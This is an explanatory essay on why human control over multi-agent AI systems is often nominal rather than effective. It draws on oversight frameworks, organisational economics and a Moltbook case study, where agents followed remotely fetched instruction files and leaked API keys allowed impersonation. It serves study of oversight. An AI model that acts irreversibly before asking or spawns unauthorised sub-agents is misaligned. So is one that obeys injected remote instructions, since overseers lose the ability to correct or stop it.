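# Nominal and effective human control in multi-agent AI systems

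## What it means to be connected to an agent and to control it

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or messages. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with software that turns the model's output into actions such as running code, sending an email or moving money. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework for the Australian government, such an agent works in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. An agent's principal is the person, organisation or other agent it acts for.

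Agents can also pass work to one another. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, and a sub-agent is one that receives its task from another agent. In delegation, the orchestrator hands over a task along with some of the authority it requires, such as a password or a spending limit. Commercial coding tools already start worker agents this way. Reid and colleagues talked with companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately linking agents outside coding.

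Somewhere above the agents there is usually a person. Whether that person is really in charge is a separate matter. Nominal control means being the recorded owner, approver or superior of an agent, whatever one can do in practice. Effective control means knowing what the agent can do, seeing what it does, and being able to change or stop it in time. (Economists draw a related line between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which lies with whoever actually determines the decision.)

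A hypothetical example helps to distinguish being connected to an agent from controlling it. A company has a backlog of ten thousand refund requests. The head of customer support hands it to an orchestrator, which starts twenty sub-agents and gives each of them five hundred requests. Every sub-agent has a login to the order database, an email account and permission to issue refunds. Each closes about one request a minute, so if they start at eight in the morning they finish at about twenty past four. The bank sends the refunds out every hour, on the hour, and the support team can cancel a refund until it is sent.

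### Connection as a path in a graph

Draw a point for every agent and every person, and an arrow from each agent to whoever it answers to for its task. The drawing is a directed graph, meaning a set of points with one-way arrows between them. A reporting chain for an agent *a* is a path *a* → *v*₁ → *v*₂ → … → *v*ₖ in which every step follows an arrow and the last point, *v*ₖ, is a person. A system has connectivity if every agent in it has at least one reporting chain. (Graph theorists use "connected" for other properties as well; only this one matters here.)

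The refund system has 22 points and 21 arrows. Twenty arrows run from the sub-agents to the orchestrator, and one runs from the orchestrator to the head of support. Every sub-agent is two steps from a person, so connectivity holds. It would fail if two agents answered only to each other, or if a sub-agent kept running after its orchestrator had shut down and had nobody else to answer to.

Connectivity is easy to check. A computer can start from the people, follow the arrows backwards, and mark every agent it reaches. Any agent left unmarked is not connected. This takes seconds even for a very large system, but it requires an accurate list of the arrows. That list can be hard to get when agents can start other agents, and Reid and colleagues count unauthorised sub-agents among the ways such systems fail.

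### Two systems with the same graph

Suppose the company runs the refund system in one of two versions. In the live-view version, the head of support has a screen that shows every sub-agent's actions as they happen, and a button beside each sub-agent's name that stops it within seconds. In the daily-summary version, she gets an email written by the orchestrator at six each evening, and has no live screen or stop buttons.

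Suppose also that the orchestrator mistakenly tells the sub-agents that customers may return goods for ninety days, when the limit is thirty. With the live view, the head of support may notice at 8:04 that a customer has just been refunded for a ten-week-old order. She then stops the sub-agents, cancels the wrong refunds before the bank sends them, and corrects the instructions. With the daily summary, she opens the email an hour after the last payment has left the bank. The email may not mention a problem, because all ten thousand requests were closed and the orchestrator detected no error.

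The two versions have the same graph, but the head of support can stop a bad refund in only one of them. Connectivity therefore cannot establish control. Labeling the arrows with what information passes along them and how quickly would distinguish the two versions, but the labels would show the difference, not the connections themselves.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats a case much like the daily summary as an open problem for the European Union's AI Act. The Act's human-oversight rules have to make sense even when a chain of delegating agents produces the result and no person is shown each intermediate output. The live view is also harder to follow than it sounds, because if twenty sub-agents each close one request a minute, a request closes every three seconds on average.

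Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical and technical systems, has its own version of the gap between reaching something and controlling it. In that field a system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any starting state to any final state in finite time. As *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) sets out, a system is uncontrollable if the input signal cannot get to some node, so reachability is necessary. It is not sufficient. Take a hub with state *x*₁, two leaves with states *x*₂ and *x*₃, and one outside signal *u* that enters at the hub:

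d*x*₁/d*t* = *b*·*u*  d*x*₂/d*t* = *a*₂·*x*₁  d*x*₃/d*t* = *a*₃·*x*₁

The signal reaches both leaves but can only move them in a fixed ratio. Multiplying the second equation by *a*₃ and the third by *a*₂, then subtracting, makes the right-hand side zero, so *a*₃·*x*₂ − *a*₂·*x*₃ never changes, whatever the value of *u*. With twenty leaves, the same algebra shows that a single signal at the hub can move the system in only two of its twenty-one independent directions, and full control would take twenty separate signals.

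This result supports only limited conclusions about multi-agent AI systems. It is about linear systems, and even there, one leaf that feeds back on itself is enough to make the three-node star controllable from the hub. An orchestrator can also write twenty different instructions, which the hub in the equations cannot. And the head of support wants to stop bad refunds, which doesn't require being able to put her agents into any state she likes. Still, if her only channel runs through the orchestrator, she depends on it to single out sub-agent seven.

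### Control without connection

A person can also control an agent without being connected to it, at least where control means the power to stop it. The administrator who runs the company's login servers is not in the graph, and no agent reports to her, but she can revoke all twenty accounts with one command. The bank could freeze the company's payments, and someone in a data centre could unplug a machine.

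Giving the administrator her own arrow in the graph would change what an arrow means, from an agent answering to somebody to somebody being able to interfere with the agent. The graph would then also have to show the electricity company as every agent's superior, because it could cut off their power.

The administrator's control is crude, though. She can halt the sub-agents but not correct them, and she doesn't know the refund policy, so she has little idea when to halt them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also cautions that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against AI agents. Revoking an account doesn't recover money that has already been sent. A reporting chain is neither sufficient nor necessary for control, but it helps here because an administrator who sees something odd can look up whom to call.

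### Four conditions of effective control

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to name four things a person needs to supervise an agent effectively: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time when it fails. The ability to intervene depends heavily on the other three.

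Knowledge includes knowing how the agent tends to go wrong. If the head of support has never heard that sub-agents misread dates, she will not check dates. Passi and Singh point out that an agent that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

A person needs more than a log to see what a group of agents is doing. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents including an orchestrator, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a record of 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading. If each refund request produced only a hundredth as much text, the log for the whole backlog would still exceed 700,000 words, and reading this record of one day's work would take about fifty hours.

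A person can change an agent's behaviour by stopping it, cutting its access to data, requiring confirmation for certain actions or forbidding others. In a system with an orchestrator, it matters whether these measures act on a sub-agent directly or go through the orchestrator. A stop button that cuts off a sub-agent's account works whatever the orchestrator does, whereas a message asking the orchestrator to stop the sub-agents works only if the orchestrator passes it on and the sub-agents comply.

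Then there is time. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is notification rather than control, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it. The condition fits into one line:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is permanent

For the refunds, the right-hand side is at most an hour, and only a few seconds for a refund issued just before the bank's deadline. In the daily-summary version, noticing alone can take ten hours. The live view does far better, but it is still too slow for a refund issued one second before nine.

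Products often supply only some of the four. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", because the system asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it at any point. These features provide means, and perhaps time. Passi and Singh observe that builders commonly neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done. They call the result nominal oversight, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

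All four conditions come in degrees, and a person may meet them for three sub-agents out of twenty. Several people can also meet the conditions jointly. For example, a head of support who knows the policy and an administrator who can switch the agents off may together control agents that neither controls alone, provided they can contact each other.

### Watching and stopping

Passi and Singh use "oversight" broadly, to include control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a useful distinction between the two. They define control, following the management literature, as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which people exercise before or during an operation. Oversight is watching and reviewing what others do, either after the fact or at the level of policy. An alarm that flags unusual refunds is a form of oversight, but it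 prevents nothing unless somebody can act on it. Manheim and Homewood therefore argue that oversight aimed at prevention requires control.

Supervision and control can exist without each other. A fuel injector pump runs too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers control it by setting its limits beforehand. Someone who reads a daily summary of an agent's refunds oversees today's refunds but doesn't control them. She has some control over tomorrow's, because she can change the agent's instructions tonight.

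Whether someone oversees or controls a system also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of a production line oversees the machines but helps control what the factory ships. Manheim and Homewood regard that choice as a management decision with practical consequences, and ask only that organisations state which method they rely on.

### Tracking and tracing

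If engineers can control a pump that nobody watches, then control does not always require a person nearby. The best-known philosophical account of control reaches the same conclusion. It grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. The phrase spread quickly, but as Liu and Xu note in *Human-controllable AI* (2025), it still has no universally accepted definition.

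*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over a machine, tracking and tracing. It derives them from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own.

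Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so it would have behaved differently if those reasons or the facts had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A system can produce good results without tracking the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. The refund agents could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that they pay whoever writes the angriest email, and that the angriest customers so far have all had broken goods. Their record would be perfect, but they would also pay an angry fraudster. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking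 unless it includes cases in which the right reason and the wrong one would lead to different decisions.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one of the people who design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

Tracing is much more demanding than the reporting chain it resembles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so tracing fails. The refund system has the same problem if a software vendor takes the programmers' place and the head of support takes the commanders'.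 All twenty-one agents then have a reporting chain that ends in a person who doesn't understand them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on, for example, has little control. But they also deny that control has to be direct, or close in space and time. The relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the operator. Nor does meaningful control guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack also has it.

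Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this to agents. They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only afterwards. They give the example of an AI secretary that turns down meetings for a professor. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, which the professor would reject on reflection. They propose setting the terms before the agent starts: its purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and the triggers that bring a human back in. The principal then reviews each run and revises the terms.

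Preset limits could give the head of support much better control, even if she still got only one summary email a day and the graph stayed the same. She could cap every refund at fifty euros and have the payment software suspend any sub-agent that approves more than eight requests in ten. How much this helped would depend on what she foresaw. Manheim and Homewood stress that preset limits can replace human attention only where designers can spell out all the relevant scenarios. That is far easier for a pump than for an agent that reads complaints in free text. Baum and colleagues distinguish a supervisory role that somebody actually occupies from one that exists only by formal assignment. They would defer the deployment of high-risk systems where current technology cannot make an agent follow and document its terms.

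### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a rule from research on human–machine systems, which concerns the fit between a person's position and that person's powers:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody measures responsibility, authority and ability on a common scale, so the signs between them are easiest to read as inclusion. People should answer only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. Ability here includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver may have final authority over a self-driving car but be unable to use it after an hour of not paying attention, or when the warning comes at the last second. A manager who signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates is in much the same position. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude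 that final authority without ability is not enough.

In the daily-summary version without preset limits, the head of support is responsible for ten thousand refunds and has the authority to stop any of them, but in practice cannot. Passi and Singh use an existing term, "moral crumple zone", for people whose position lets them take the blame for harm but not prevent it. The company could fix the mismatch by giving her the screen and the stop buttons, or by moving the responsibility to whoever decided that one email a day was enough.

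The login administrator passes the test. She can cut off every agent, but she has no authority to do so unless someone asks her, and she isn't responsible for refunds. A company full of people in her position would also pass, even though nobody would be responsible for anything. The rule prevents people from being blamed for what they cannot control, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is in control. For that, the company must also meet the tracing condition, which requires a particular person who knows they are responsible for the refunds and understands the agents.

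## Why authority weakens in long and wide hierarchies

Long before AI agents existed, managers were approving things they hadn't looked at, and economists have modelled how this happens. The models mostly concern how many subordinates each superior has and how many levels lie between the top and the people who do the work.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, begin with a corporate hierarchy in which each level can overrule the one below but rarely does. Shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

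### Who decides when the superior knows less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look identical at first, and at least one would be a disaster for each of them, so neither wants to pick blindly. The superior investigates and, with probability *E*, learns what every project is worth. The subordinate also investigates and learns this with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder.

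If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate learns this, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it benefits her on average and a project she chose herself might be a disaster. If neither learns it, no project goes ahead, since the subordinate would rather admit his ignorance than guess.

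The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the superior has the right to overrule him every time. With *e* = 0.9, the results for an attentive and a busy superior are:

| | *E* = 0.8 | *E* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The superior chooses | 80% | 5% |
| The subordinate chooses and the superior approves | 18% | 85.5% |
| Nobody knows enough and nothing happens | 2% | 9.5% |

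How much the busy superior loses depends on how similar the two people's goals are. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and *c* the fraction of *B* that she gets on average from his. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*ecB*

If *c* is 0.95, this comes to 97% of *B* for the attentive superior and 86% for the busy one. If *c* is 0.5, the figures are 89% and 48%. A superior loses fairly little when real authority passes to somebody who wants nearly the same things.

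The superior also has less reason to investigate when her subordinate is more competent and like-minded. Knowing the projects gets her *B*, and not knowing gets her *ecB* on average, so knowledge is worth (1 − *ce*)*B*. With *e* = 0.9, that is 55% of *B* when *c* is 0.5 but only 14.5% when *c* is 0.95. Her reduced checking resembles the complacency that Passi and Singh describe in people who oversee reliable systems, except that she is making no mistake, because in the model checking him isn't worth much of her time.

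Supervision also weakens the subordinate's incentive to investigate. If his favourite project is worth *b* to him, he gains (1 − *E*)*b* from investigating, which shrinks as *E* rises because the superior is more likely to replace his project with hers. Aghion and Tirole therefore see a trade-off between control and initiative. A subordinate may also hold back information that would make the superior's investigation easier. He shares it only if the fraction of *b* he gets from her favourite project exceeds *e*. If *e* = 0.9, her favourite must be worth more than 90% as much to him as his own.

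Urgency pushes the superior further towards rubber-stamping. Suppose that a proposed project will earn money for another *T* minutes, and that in each minute of investigation she has a probability *h* of discovering her favourite. Waiting a minute costs her *cB*, the income she expects from starting now. It also gives her a chance *h* of earning an extra (1 − *c*)*B* for each of the remaining minutes. Ignoring interest, she should investigate only if

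*hT* > *c*/(1 − *c*)

With *h* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, reading the proposal is worthwhile only if *T* is more than 90 minutes. For anything shorter-lived, she does best to approve the proposal unread.

Real authority is difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but note that subordinates withhold proposals they expect to be rejected. A superior with a long run of approvals might therefore never review proposals, or might review them so carefully that subordinates don't send her bad ones.

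### More subordinates, less attention

Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a superior with *m* identical subordinates. Her cost of effort depends on *mE*, the total attention she gives them. She keeps investigating until the marginal cost of attention equals (1 − *ce*)*B*. If *e* stays at 0.9, this condition fixes *mE*, so *E* is inversely proportional to the number of subordinates. A superior who learns the facts in 80% of cases with one subordinate learns them in 5% of cases with sixteen. The two columns of the table could describe the same person before and after her department grew. If the subordinates show more initiative in response to their new freedom, *e* rises and *E* falls further.

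The attention each subordinate receives can differ greatly from the average. Aghion and Tirole mention other equilibria in which the superior gives all her attention to some subordinates and none to the rest.

They also find that a firm does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded. If everyone's behaviour stayed the same, an extra subordinate would take up more attention than he is worth. But the overload convinces subordinates that their superior will leave them alone, so they work harder. In principle she could get the same effect by taking time off, but nobody would believe she'd stay away when she had time to interfere.

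None of this says how many subordinates are too many. Research on human–robot interaction has a rule of thumb for that. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, meaning how long a person can leave it alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can run, called the fan-out, is then about

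neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each robot has a neglect time of ten minutes and an interaction time of two, a person can attend to five others before the first needs attention again, so she can handle six in total.

Olsen and Wood tested a version of this equation in *Fan-out*. They replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot can work effectively before it needs a new command. They did this because people may not want to leave a robot unwatched even when it can carry on alone. In their search tasks, robots added beyond a certain number contributed little.

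Even six is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the robots take turns. If they need help at random moments, with the same average times, two will sometimes need it together and at other times none will. A standard queueing calculation, with exponentially distributed times, shows that on average about four of the six robots are then running, slightly more than one is waiting for help, and the person has nothing to do 19% of the time. Later models account for waiting and the time lost switching between robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) introduces one and reports that it is more accurate than its predecessors.

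Fan-out also measures how many machines a person can keep productive, which may be more than she can control. In the refund example, if the head of support looked after twenty sub-agents at two minutes each, she would leave each one alone for 38 minutes at a time. A sub-agent that went wrong just after her visit would close 38 requests before she came back. Because the bank pays on the hour, there is about a 63% chance that the bank would have sent some of the money by then.

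### What gets lost between levels

An organisation with more workers than one person can supervise usually adds a layer of supervisors. If everyone can supervise six subordinates, one person can reach 36 workers through one intermediate layer and 1,296 through three. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled the loss of control that the extra layers cause.

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts that Williamson based his argument on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or picture along a chain. In one experiment, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a drawing of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything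 important. In a firm, instructions travel down such a chain and information about the work travels up it. The economist Kenneth Boulding thought that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". A superior also has limited capacity, so when the firm grows she has to give up detail about the old parts to learn anything about the new ones.

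Williamson's control loss doesn't require anybody to be disloyal. It occurs even if everyone shares the same goals, and conflicting goals make it worse.

Let *α* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A hierarchy with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers, so the fraction that survives to the bottom is *α*ⁿ⁻¹. If *α* is 0.9, five levels preserve 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of what the top intended. A sixth level adds a fifth handover and brings the figure down to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With *s* subordinates per superior and a constant *θ* for the productivity of a worker, Williamson's formula for the firm's output is

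*Q* = *θ*(*αs*)ⁿ⁻¹

An additional level thus multiplies the workforce by *s* but the output only by *αs*. The wage bill grows with the workforce, so at some point another level costs more than it earns.

That can happen abruptly. Suppose every superior has ten subordinates and earns one and a half times as much as each of them, and a perfectly directed worker produces goods worth twice their wage after other costs. With *α* = 0.9 and five levels, the firm has 10,000 workers and a profit of about 1,360 workers' wages. With six levels and 100,000 workers, the profit drops to about 450. With seven levels, the firm loses more than 110,000.

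A flatter hierarchy helps only if supervision doesn't suffer too much. If each superior had a hundred subordinates, the same 10,000 workers would need three levels instead of five. If *α* stayed at 0.9, 81% (0.9²) of the original intentions would survive. But a superior with a hundred subordinates has less time for each, so *α* will probably fall. The flatter firm preserves more of the original intentions than the five-level firm only if its *α* stays above 0.81.

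Several economists have disputed that control loss limits the size of a firm. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that whether there is a limit depends on how supervision works, and that there is none if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this argument needs bold extra assumptions, and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if unpredictable checks stop people from shirking, somebody who works hard on a garbled instruction still does the wrong thing.

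Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring can shrink errors as a message moves down the hierarchy. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. Their answer is right for a worker who has only the message from the level above. It is much less convincing if the worker can read the original instruction, or if the head of the firm sometimes visits the factory floor, because the message can then bypass the levels in between. Williamson's formula describes organisations in which messages cannot bypass any level.

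Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a badly informed superior asks worse questions and so gets worse information. Control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when the simulation ran longer. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and control did not collapse. It did once they raised the quality of the questions to the power 1.2. They justify this change with Bartlett's finding that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. However, the conjecture clearly depends on the change, and they acknowledge that the model proves nothing.

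Other models also support the more modest claim that long hierarchies are inefficient. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, likewise derive a limit on firm size from the cost of operating the hierarchy, and in their model the degree of inefficiency varies with the hierarchy's length.

### When another overseer makes things worse

In Williamson's model, middle managers pass on instructions imperfectly but don't choose whether to do their job. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) examines what happens when supervision takes effort and supervisors need an incentive to do it. Its main example is a democracy, where voters are at the top of a long chain and know little about what officials do. The paper is a draft with some proofs missing.

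An official chooses whether to work hard, under conditions that may be good or bad. Suppose, for illustration, that if he works hard he succeeds 72% of the time in good conditions and 40% in bad ones, and if he doesn't, 27% and 15%. With no overseer, the voters keep him after a success and dismiss him after a failure. If he values the job enough, he works hard whatever the conditions.

Now the voters hire an overseer, who can investigate the official, though this takes effort, and then keeps or fires him before the result is known. The voters see the result and the overseer's decision, but not whether he investigated. To give him a reason to investigate, they have to tie his job to whether his decision matches the result, for instance by retaining him if he kept an official who then succeeded or fired one and a failure followed. This rewards the overseer for predicting the result, so he fires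 an official he finds working hard in bad conditions, where failure is more likely than success. The official foresees this and stops working hard in bad conditions. No salary for either of them solves the problem, and the voters can end up with less effort from the official than they had without an overseer.

Adding a senior overseer above the first can solve this problem. The voters judge the senior overseer by whether his decision about the junior overseer matches the result, and ignore what the junior overseer did to the official. The senior overseer keeps the junior one only after learning that the official worked hard in good conditions. He is more likely to learn this if the junior overseer has also investigated, so the junior overseer investigates to protect his own job. Because that job no longer depends on whether he fires the official, the junior overseer can reward hard work in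 both good and bad conditions. If the official and both overseers are paid enough, the official works hard in both.

The solution is rather fragile because the junior overseer is free to judge the official fairly but has no reason to do so. A slight preference for keeping a friend would change his decision. Landa and Le Bihan also leave out collusion between overseers and the people they oversee.

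Adding a third or later overseer may reduce the total pay needed to keep everyone investigating, or lead to more effort for the same pay. But if the pay is too low to make the new overseer investigate, the overseers below him lose their reason to investigate, and the official slacks off.

One less intuitive finding is that no overseer investigates if they all see the result before they decide, because each can go along with it. Another is that no chain of overseers will get the official to work hard if the same result, whether success or failure, is more likely whatever he does. The overseer at the top can then guess the result without looking, and so can everybody who knows how he will guess.

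### Which assumptions carry over to AI agents

The problem of limited attention carries over almost unchanged from human organizations to AI systems, at least for the person at the top. She has the same number of hours whether her subordinates are people or programs, and she can tire of approving one request after another. AI agents may make the problem worse. A firm takes months to hire sixteen people, whereas an orchestrator can start sixteen sub-agents in moments. Faster work also leaves less time to investigate any particular decision.

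An AI agent can also have private information. After reading five hundred refund requests, it has information that its supervisor lacks, which is all that the formula (1 − *E*)*e* requires. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. However, a company can record everything an AI agent does and rerun the same request to see whether the answer changes, which it can't do with an employee. This raises *E* only if a person or program examines the results.

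A company has less influence over an AI agent's goals than over an employee's. Aghion and Tirole note that employers can bring subordinates' goals closer to their own through recruitment, training and rules. Park points out that the vendor of a commercial AI model has already done much of the training, and that customers can't undo it. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that instils the vendor's values, testing them on twenty business decisions. The version with this training was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to.

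It is more doubtful that AI agents share the self-interest these models assume. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate works less when his superior is likely to overrule him, and there is no obvious reason why a refund agent would. If it doesn't, close supervision of AI agents takes time but doesn't reduce their initiative, which removes one of the main arguments for leaving subordinates alone. Landa and Le Bihan's chain depends even more on self-interest, since everyone in it acts to keep a job, and it is not clear what would give an AI overseer a similar motive. Their point about guessable results still applies to human overseers, because someone who supervises agents that succeed 95% of the time can approve everything unread and be right 95% of the time.

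Aghion and Tirole also assume that a subordinate who knows nothing will admit it. An AI agent that made a proposal anyway would decide more often than the formula implies. With *E* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.9, a superior who approved everything she couldn't judge would leave 95% of decisions to the agent, and the agent would be guessing in a tenth of those.

Williamson's formula changes most when applied to AI agents, because software can forward an instruction word for word through any number of levels. But orchestrators usually write new instructions for each sub-agent, so they can leave things out just as a middle manager can. A simple remedy is to attach the person's original instruction to every sub-task.

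Multiplying 0.9 by itself also assumes that each level loses a tenth of what reaches it. That may be wrong if every level runs on the same AI model. In the extreme case, all the levels misunderstand the same tenth of the instructions, and 90% survives five handovers instead of 59%.

Shared errors are much more harmful when agents work side by side or check one another. If each of twenty sub-agents has an independent 10% chance of misreading the refund policy, about two will get it wrong, and their results can be compared with those of the other eighteen. If all twenty make the same mistakes, there is a 10% chance that every refund follows the wrong policy and nothing looks unusual. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same errors. This risk arises whenever an AI manager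 runs on the same model as its workers.

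## Moltbook: agents with a registered human owner

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based forums and comment and vote on each other's posts, much as people do on the discussion site Reddit. People are supposed only to read. Within days it became famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion about crustaceans. Each agent answers directly to one human owner, so there is no manager in between who could garble an instruction or leave something out of a report.

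### How an owner claimed an agent

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, accounts and online services. The owner gives the agent Moltbook's published instruction file, and the agent registers itself. According to a copy of the file on Playbooks, the agent sends Moltbook a name and a short description, and gets back an API key (a password for programs), a verification code and a link. It passes the link to its owner, who posts a tweet claiming the agent. Moltbook then activates the account. Under Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), this claim counted as verification that the person owned the agent, and each X account could claim one agent.

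The tweet proves that somebody with access to an X account wanted to claim the agent, but not who that person is or whose computer the agent runs on. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked at 18,651 owner accounts and found that 31% had no followers, which may mean that people created them just to claim agents.

An owner's actual power over an agent comes from controlling the computer it runs on. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write configuration files that set the agent's beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules. They can rewrite these files or shut the program down. The files are on the owner's computer, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that they can't be read through Moltbook. If a friend claimed the agent with his X account, he would become its registered owner, but the person with the computer would still have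 all the control.

An attentive owner is in a fairly good position to supervise the agent. Its posts are public, it usually checks the site only every few hours, and the owner can stop it by closing the program. However, the agent decides at each check whether to post and doesn't ask first, so an owner who reads the posts in the evening sees them after others have.

People not listed in the ownership record could steer the agent too. Anyone who has the API key, including a thief, can post under the agent's name. Moltbook also told agents to fetch a file from the site every four hours and follow the instructions in it. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that owners were therefore trusting the site's operator not to abuse this, and trusting that nobody would break into the site.

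### What Wiz found in the database

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined Moltbook in its first week. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they found a key to the entire database in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The database contained the API keys of all registered agents, so a stranger could have posted as any of them. The researchers also rewrote an existing post. They contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours later.

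The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how quickly anyone could register accounts, and it had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person with a script. A person could publish a post as an "agent" by sending the site an ordinary web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

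The average of 88 agents per owner is weak evidence for that conclusion. Anyone who had to attend to each agent would have a fan-out far below 88, but most of the accounts did nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz had told his agent to register a million accounts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) counted only 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February, or about 1.2 for each owner in Wiz's figures.

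Some people probably ran many agents. Li found that 31% of the 22,020 agents in an early sample belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name, including 167 versions of "coalition_node". A shared name can be a coincidence, as it may be for the 125 agents named after GPT. But if one person ran all 167 "coalition_node" agents and followed the rule of one agent per X account, the records would show 167 different owners. Dividing the number of agents by the number of owners can therefore understate or overstate how many agents a person runs.

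### Looking for people in the timing of posts

Li tried to identify which agents had a person behind their posts. The data cover Moltbook's first fourteen days and include 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents. Li's method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals (four hours or more, according to Moltbook's instructions). An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, but a person can tell it to post at any time.

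To measure how even the intervals are, Li uses the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

Two agents might each post five times in twenty hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 8 and 4 hours, with a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 2 hours, so its CoV is 0.4. The second leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 18 hours. Its mean gap is also 5 hours, but its CoV is about 1.7. Li would class the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

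| Timing of posts | Li's category | Agents | Share of classified agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoV below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| CoV from 0.5 to 1 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| CoV above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

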